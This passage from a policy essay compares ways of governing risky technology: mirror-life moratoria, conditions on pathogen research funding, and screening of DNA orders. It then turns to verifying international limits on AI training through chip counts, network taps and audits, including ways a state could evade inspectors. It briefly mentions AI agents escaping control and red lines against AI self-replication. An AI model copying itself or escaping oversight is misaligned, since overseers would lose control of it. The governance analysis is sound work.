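Biologists now face a similar decision about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. In theory it would work like a natural cell, but immune systems might not recognise it, and antibiotics and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might not be able to stop it. A mirror bacterium that escaped could then cause untreatable infections in people, animals and crops.

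Scientists raised the danger of mirror life in the journal *Science* as early as 1992, but public funders still went on to support the field. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, notes that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group aiming to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related work. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Open Philanthropy, a private American grant-maker, also began funding biosecurity research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, including work on mirror life.

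On 12 December 2024 an international group published a warning about mirror life in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. The group asked funders not to support the creation of mirror life and asked scientists to pause research towards it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Some members had previously worked towards mirror cells. The group does not believe that anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria.

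Other scientists, funders and public bodies responded fairly quickly:

- In February 2025 participants at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks.
- In June nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris. Many thought self-regulation would not be enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. British scientists hosted another conference in September.
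- In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, announced that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms. Several other American funders have taken similar positions.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it, as Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports.
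- By July 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had agreed on *CACDA NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which affirms that such organisms should never be created and calls for national and international safeguards.

UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but no government has made this a binding international rule. The Carnegie Endowment is convening an international group to propose policies, described in its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of the group's four co-chairs heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Another is Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and daughter of David Hamburg, the former Carnegie Corporation president. The National University of Singapore planned another scientific meeting for autumn 2026.

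Scientists disagree much more about research that stops short of a living cell. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life should be uncontroversial, and that he was disappointed not to see one. He would also prefer that nobody built a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, but he could accept one that was never put into a cell. The J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre, argues in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that existing chemical methods can meet any medical need for mirror molecules, and that it can think of no beneficial use for the bacteria.

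Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. He says in Ornes's article that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that such organisms could be created in 10 to 30 years. The danger is also partly conjecture. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria would evade immune systems is weaker. Fady wants to test this with experiments that do not bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell.

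Uncertainty about the risk is a weak reason to allow the last step, making a complete mirror cell, because the potential loss is so large and nobody has identified much of a benefit. It is a better reason to be selective about earlier steps. On Vaynman and Volpe's measures, a mirror cell would be unusually easy to limit today because nobody could mistake it for a natural organism and no army or industry depends on one. But the molecules that lead to it already have legitimate uses. A rule that covered only complete cells would leave little warning if laboratories had developed all the parts, the same breakout problem inspectors face with enriched uranium.

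The agreement has also been easy to keep so far, because scientists cannot yet do what they are being asked to give up. It will be harder to keep once a laboratory is close to succeeding and has a scientific or commercial reason to continue.

### Conditions on research money

Funders can turn a scientific norm into a rule with consequences, as the NIH did after Asilomar. For research on dangerous pathogens, the usual procedure is roughly this:

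1. The researcher and the institution check whether a proposal involves listed pathogens or kinds of experiment.
2. A committee at the institution weighs the risks and benefits and plans precautions.
3. The funder decides whether to pay, ask for changes or refuse. For the riskiest work, a separate government panel advises it.
4. If the grant goes ahead, the researcher must report unexpected results, and the funder can stop the money.

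Deciding which proposals need the extra review is the hard part. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review, but officials sent only a few projects through it. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. He ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (broadly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful) in China, Iran and other countries that his administration considers hostile or where it considers research poorly supervised. He suspended such funding at home until officials wrote a new policy, which he gave them 120 days to do. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

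The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. By then the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that the definition caught ordinary medical work. A broad definition with severe penalties is likely to stop some dangerous experiments, but it also gives institutions a reason to drop useful ones that are hard to classify. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has been more cautious about restrictions, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse without banning it.

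Grant conditions bind only those who take the grant. In October 2022 the NIH questioned whether Boston University should have consulted it about an experiment with a modified coronavirus. The university replied that it had no duty to do so because the NIH had not funded the experiment. American law regulates who may hold certain listed pathogens, regardless of who funds the work, but no comparable law requires every laboratory to submit risky experiments for review. Trump's order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding and acknowledged that closing the gap might require legislation.

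Public money still pays for much of the basic research that worries biosecurity specialists, so conditions attached to funding reach many of the researchers who do it. Such conditions would have had no effect on Biopreparat, because its funder, the Soviet government, wanted the weapons.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories of all kinds buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which gives governments a checkpoint that doesn't depend on who funds the research. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Most customers never notice the screening, but if something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order and may ask for an explanation, refuse the order or inform the authorities.

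In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common screening rules. Its members are usually estimated to have about 80 per cent of the world market. That share is a poor measure of how well screening would stop a malicious buyer, who can choose another supplier. A company that skips the checks also saves money, so voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

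Published tests have found weaknesses in both DNA suppliers' practices and their screening software. In a 2024 exercise, researchers in Massachusetts placed test orders that should have prompted questions, and most of the suppliers filled them. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs missed some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The team told the developers before publishing, and updated programs caught most of the redesigned proteins. The second result is more encouraging because software makers can correct a fault for all their customers at once. Neither test measured how likely a real attacker would be to succeed, since obtaining DNA is only one part of making a weapon.

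The law is weaker than the technology:

- **United States.** A framework of April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise it, and they missed that deadline too. In mid-2026 the heads of major AI companies, DNA suppliers and security experts signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).
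- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024. It asks suppliers and buyers to comply but does not legally oblige them to.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders and check customers. The European Parliament and the member governments have to approve it before it becomes law.

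Companies rarely ask for regulation of their own products, but a legal screening requirement would protect suppliers who already screen from cheaper rivals who do not. Record-keeping would also help investigators trace an order afterwards. An effective law would need an independent body to place regular test orders, since a company can own good software and still ignore its warnings.

Screening DNA synthesis orders is more like export controls on centrifuge parts than arms control inspections. It makes a dangerous project slower and easier to detect without requiring anyone to open a military site. A government with its own synthesis equipment could avoid screening, so it protects most against individuals and small groups.

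### Laboratories built with a rival's money

CTR started its biological work with the remains of the Soviet programme. It paid to dismantle a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have produced anthrax on a large scale in wartime. It then helped former Soviet states move scattered collections of dangerous pathogens into fewer, better-guarded buildings and train people to diagnose outbreaks.

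The public health benefit is easier to see than the security benefit. A laboratory that can identify a deliberate release can also identify an ordinary epidemic, so its staff get regular practice and the host has a reason to keep it open. The Lugar Center in Tbilisi, which opened in 2011 and is named after the senator, became central to Georgia's response to COVID-19. But guards and locks protect pathogens less well than they protect plutonium, because a thief needs only a tiny sample and the owner may not notice the loss. Many of these organisms also occur in nature.

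Between 2005 and June 2022, the Pentagon spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites in Ukraine. Russia had long claimed that American-funded laboratories near its borders were developing weapons, and it repeated the charge when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

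Russia used both of the convention's procedures. At a special meeting in September 2022, members could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten Council members abstained. Russia produced no persuasive evidence, but neither procedure led to an authoritative finding that could clear Ukraine.

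Critics can fairly say that a defence ministry was a poor sponsor for the programme. American officials needed its budget and legal authority, but military money made ordinary disease research look suspicious. Openness can help with undecided audiences. After Russia made accusations against the Lugar Center, Georgia let foreign experts tour it in November 2018. Russia was invited but did not attend, and the experts who did reported nothing that contradicted the centre's stated purpose.

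Programmes run by civilian specialists may be harder to attack. EBRC's *Strengthening Safety and Security of Biological Research Globally* describes workshops that the American research consortium designed to support the convention. They cover running high-containment laboratories in Latin America and reviewing risky research, the latter in Bangkok in November 2026. Such training costs far less than a building and enables participants to inspect their own institutions, though it cannot replace worn-out safety equipment.

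### What carried over

Of these mechanisms, routine verification transfers least well to biology. Inspectors of missiles and uranium had objects to count and knew what quantity mattered. Biology has no equivalent of either, and an alarm is more likely to be false than true. Investigations after a suspicious outbreak or a specific tip are more promising, but under the Biological Weapons Convention they still depend on the Security Council, except where someone alleges an actual attack.

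Expert self-governance and funding conditions carried over well within publicly funded science, especially when researchers acted before anyone had invested much in the dangerous work. Assistance also carried over in practice, and it benefited ordinary people more than dismantling missiles does. But it was much easier to portray as a threat, because a laboratory built to study dangerous organisms safely looks like one built to misuse them.

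New effort would probably achieve the most in supply control. Governments can require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders without first settling their own disagreements over verification. Many companies already screen, and legislators can use test orders to check whether the rule is working.

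## Verifying limits on advanced AI

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, working for months. This gives inspectors a large quantity of hardware to count, which they lack in biology. Only a few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML of the Netherlands alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The finished chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity. Ten thousand H100s, common AI chips designed by the American company Nvidia, draw about 10 megawatts.

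Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start from compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Baker and colleagues argue that electricity has too many other uses to serve as an alternative, and that data and algorithms take up too little space. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise finds that chips and data centres are the only input to AI progress with a notable physical footprint.

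An agreement might limit the size of training runs, halt them, or require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the verification work is the same in each case. Inspectors have to find out which models, data and code the chips have been processing so that someone can run the required tests on them.

### Four claims to check

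Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the owners of large computing clusters would confidentially declare their chips and what they use them for. A verifier would then check four claims:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. The models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. Nobody used the declared data centres for undeclared work.
4. Nobody has hidden data centres, or large numbers of scattered chips, that could break the rules.

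A cheat will look for the weakest check, so if four checks have a 95, 90, 90 and 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, the system as a whole has about a 20 per cent chance. The second claim also depends on the quality of the tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so inspectors might confirm that they have the right model but be unable to tell whether it is safe.

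Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Each could in principle support all four claims, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Could states use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Not reliably. Many chips have some of these features, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
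| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | No. Engineers still have to develop and test them |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help to estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | No, for the same reason |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Yes |
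| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Yes |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and sensors | Yes, possibly without the other side's consent |

The three layers that states could use now all depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. If each person involved in a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government would also choose people it trusted, and it will need fewer of them as AI systems do more of the research.

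Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology by entering data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. But that would expose more of the owner's secrets. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to be switched on again for permitted work. Since most of their work is harmless and valuable, the parties to an agreement would then give up much less.

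### Counting chips

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips but somebody has secretly removed 1,000. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Checking about 299 gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, by the same sampling formula that inspectors use for nuclear material.

To judge whether that is good enough, inspectors need to know what the missing chips could do. Assume that each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the owner gets 40 per cent of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

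1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and this year's are probably larger. The missing chips could perform about a third of the operations needed to reach the European threshold, but less than 1 per cent of those in a leading training run.

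Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four specified a limit above which training would be forbidden, and these limits ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The choice makes an enormous difference to the inspectors, as the same assumptions show:

| Limit on one training run (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Random checks for a 95% chance of noticing that many missing from 100,000 |
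|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | about 925 |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | about 92 |
| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | about 8 |
| 10²⁷ | about 320,000 | More chips than the country has declared |

Even 925 checks would be a modest job, but finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to their owners, but had identified the buildings that held only 15 per cent. It was looking only for large sites, and a government with access to sales records could learn much more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

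According to a single study of public imagery, satellite images should reveal most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, if the owner makes no effort to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, though intelligence agencies may do better than the study suggests. On the assumptions above, a site with 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and a little over 10²⁶ in a year. Satellites could therefore help a good deal to verify a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but verifying a limit of 10²⁴ would require governments to account for almost every chip.

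Tracking new chips as they leave the factory is more promising, because there are so few factories. If it worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. But they do not conclude that most research should go into detection, since progress there may be harder.

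### Prototypes and pilots

One problem with monitoring a data centre is finding a device that both sides trust, as it was with the information barriers designed for warheads. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that avoids it:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the data.
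2. The auditor receives and stores the hashes, while the company keeps the data.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes. The company sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether they fit the declared work without showing them to the auditor.

Passive optical splitters let the company see everything that goes to the auditor, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If the company has misreported one record in a thousand, challenging 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much data the centre handles.

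The design is meant to make it infeasible to get results out secretly through the monitored cables, but it does not directly stop forbidden work inside the building. It assumes that inspectors have secured the building and that the secure facility can repeat the declared computations accurately, a problem other researchers are still working on. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported that a small group of engineers was working on such technology.

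Other tools have reached the pilot stage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They used a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data to each other. Baker and colleagues count this as a real use of the technology but expect that hackers could break current versions.

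Governments may get more practice at verification from enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers at known locations. Officials could also compare a buyer's stated use with its line of business, or audit how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. These checks would help catch smugglers now and could later support an agreement to limit advanced AI. But one side imposes export controls on another, so a rival might well see the same tools as foreign surveillance.

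Companies could also begin by reporting how they use their own compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants each leading company to disclose how much it uses for improving its models, for safety research and for serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Lifland argues that almost any limit short of a shutdown depends on these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

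Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate how a company might slow down by cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. They concede that the basic reporting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to misreport. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a million chips of the kind in the example could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With that margin of error, auditors could easily confirm a cut from 66 to 20 per cent, but they could not enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

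### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley warns that better tools may not bring a deal closer. He considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and accept monitoring. They could still train models as large as they liked, but neither would be taken by surprise.

To check the declarations, monitors might ask for records of chip stocks, chip use and network traffic. The same records could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. This is the transparency–security trade-off again, and Daley thinks AI may worsen it. Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also be used to infer sensitive information from data that looks harmless. For example, a series of compliance reports might reveal how often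 a laboratory starts new experiments. Governments also have to consider what a rival could learn from stored records using future software.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's country use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

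In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better tools reduce the access that monitors need, but they may also reduce the access that is safe to give. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI compute. The satellites used to verify SALT give some reason for optimism, but they needed no cooperation from the other side, and Daley's argument mainly concerns data that a government has to hand over.

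Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the monitored side check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of relying on a promise that they would ignore everything irrelevant. Technical staff would test how much the system leaks when somebody queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but he says this does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would provide some filterability, because the company could see everything the auditor receives.

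Daley also wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions become fixed, in much shorter cycles than the Group of Scientific Experts needed. Monitors should check training runs while they are under way, because someone may have copied the model by the time training ends. Violations should bring graduated penalties, from extra inspections to suspended market access. Daley expects these measures to slow the feedback loop but not to stop it.

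### How long compute will be worth counting

Compute is only a proxy for what AI systems can do, and developers need less of it for the same ability as they find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by half every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. The 1,000 missing chips in the example could do that many in 90 days. A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

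Scher and Thiergart note that developers could also spread a large training run across several medium-sized data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. This is one reason they would rather track chips than buildings. They suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow link to the outside could still answer users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code.

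A limit on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. Many models now give better answers if they spend more compute reasoning about each question, so their abilities can grow without a new training run. Baker and colleagues would cover large-scale use as well as training, which would partly solve the problem, but they acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

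Downloadable models are the hardest case. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that nobody can recall once people have copied it. Further training can then change the model's behaviour with far less compute than the original training took. One of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid further training above 10²³ operations. On the assumptions used here, about 32 chips could reach that limit in 90 days. The same draft would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, so inspections would have to cover even small clusters.

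Restricting research could slow gains in efficiency. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* distinguishes research that an agreement would monitor from research it would ban. Verification would be easier because researchers need compute to test ideas and few people can advance the frontier. But the small number of experts will matter less as AI systems do more of the research, and governments would be supervising ideas as well as machines.

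Counting compute is therefore a good way to get several years' warning of the largest AI projects, but a poor way to permanently prevent anyone from gaining a particular AI ability. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that the world will eventually need defences against what AI can do, and that verification can at best provide time to prepare them.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American security researchers, think this approach is based on the wrong precedent. They give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

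AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses throughout the economy and the armed forces, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. AI may help someone build a weapon, but so can doctoral training in physics, which governments do not regulate as a weapon.

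AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and export controls encourage other countries to develop their own. Better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips, and people can copy knowledge and models indefinitely. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere.

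Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" would rather adapt institutions that already set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They think designing an IAEA-style body takes time away from this more practical work.

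*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a rival will reject an agreement that seems to lock in the leader's advantage. A third group uses the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments can at least consider radical ideas. These uses are a good answer to the claim that the comparison is useless. However, Hatz selected works that explicitly look for nuclear lessons, so her sample leaves out most of the people who thought the comparison was not worth trying.

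In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend nuclear arms control as the main precedent for military AI, because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers building measures that each side could verify. They concede that AI is digital, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They also point out that INF Treaty inspectors could tell two missiles apart by a physical measurement, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

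Horowitz and Kahn make a strong case against a lasting regime to keep AI from spreading, but their case is weaker against a temporary agreement between two governments to limit the largest training runs. Such an agreement would not need chips to be as scarce as plutonium. Countries can also agree to limit a technology whose value grows gradually. Each extra battleship made a navy only somewhat stronger, yet the naval powers agreed to limit tonnage in 1922. AI's wide range of uses is a more serious obstacle, and is one reason Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their "dead zone".

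Another article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could begin a slowdown without waiting for futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. That access would probably produce better evidence than any instrument available today, but governments would have to accept the kind of exposure that has prevented most arms control.

AI negotiators could also learn from institutions outside the nuclear field. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a strong parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons. It also compares cloud companies to banks, which have to know their customers and report suspicious activity. The comparison with banks fails for a company or government that owns its data centre, since no intermediary is involved.

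### How an AI agreement should end

A limit on AI development would also hold back medicines, products and economic growth, so governments will want to know when it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental agreements, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered what would happen if a member wanted to leave early.

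Finke says the parties to an AI treaty would have to agree on what they were trying to prevent as well as on the limit itself. A government worried about losing control of AI might want to keep the limit after one worried about unemployment was ready to lift it. Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing the limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave each state and how well they have worked in earlier treaties.

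| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
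| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

In Finke's grading, which rests on personal judgement, progress on safety and preparedness is the condition that best tracks the danger, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

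A temporary limit would give the parties time to learn, but it could expire, as New START did, while the danger remained. Companies that expected it to end could also spend the last year preparing to expand. Automatic renewal would reduce both problems.

The notice period is also rather short. Finke based it on the fastest construction of a leading data centre, about four months, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But a member that already had the chips would not need to build anything, and could start a forbidden training run the day it left unless inspectors had kept the extra chips switched off until then.

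*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why stocks of chips matter in a longer pause. Gan modelled a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Under an agreement, both countries pause development but keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so after two years a follower that secretly resumed development could catch up in less than six months.

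The leader would have less time to respond, and deterring a breakout would take more monitoring. In the example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. If both countries also did verified safety research, the agreement could last about 25 months, and if monitoring cost half as much, about 32. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. None of these versions would last as long as the five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, envisaged in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an American research group.

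The figures are illustrations rather than forecasts because they come from assumed costs and benefits. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets, which could shorten the agreement further. But the mechanism is plausible. If growing stocks of chips make a breakout faster, an agreement should limit those stocks as well as training. Otherwise, both sides could comply fully and still become able to break out more quickly every year. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap chip production.

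## Expert channels, funding and assistance for AI safety

Inspectors can count chips, but a few companies hold most of the knowledge about what the chips are doing. This is a problem for expert channels, funding and assistance alike. The physicists at the Pugwash conferences often advised the governments that owned nuclear weapons. By contrast, a university expert on AI may never have seen a leading company's training run, and an employee who has seen one usually cannot discuss it with outsiders.

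### Four expert bodies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together unofficially, much as Pugwash did with Soviet and Western ones. The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of the evidence, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN has its own scientific panel, and several governments have linked their AI testing institutes in a network.

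| Body | Members | Output | Access to leaders | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Mostly senior academics from China and the West, with a few former officials | Joint statements from meetings in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | Participants' personal contacts | Unofficial, with no power to bind anyone |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, including China | A review of the evidence, without policy recommendations | Governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Second edition came out in February without American backing |
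| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 people serving in a personal capacity | A yearly summary of the evidence | Presents its findings to a dialogue open to all UN members | Members took office in February, after the United States voted against their appointment |
| Network of government AI institutes | Founded by nine countries and the European Union | Joint tests and shared methods | Members belong to their governments | Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member |

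The Dialogues have probably gone furthest in finding common language. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Some participants are well connected. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xi Jinping wrote personally to Yao in June 2024. But that letter praised Yao's career and isn't evidence that he changed a policy. Pugwash's record is a reason to be cautious about inferring policy changes from such connections.

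The AI safety institutes have better technical access. The British and American ones have tested unreleased models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. China set up a counterpart in 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is outside the institutes' network. Chinese experts therefore take part only in bodies that see little of the leading companies' unpublished work.

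The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts faced a similar difficulty and practised on earthquakes, which were not secret. Downloadable AI models could serve the same purpose. American and Chinese testers could run the same safety test on the same public model, compare results and find out why they differed, without either side revealing anything confidential. They would learn less about the most advanced models, but they would have a tested method ready if their governments ever wanted one.

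### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under President Joe Biden. In September 2026 the two sides discussed AI again during their economic consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted an emergency line for major dangers such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

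Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" in both places.

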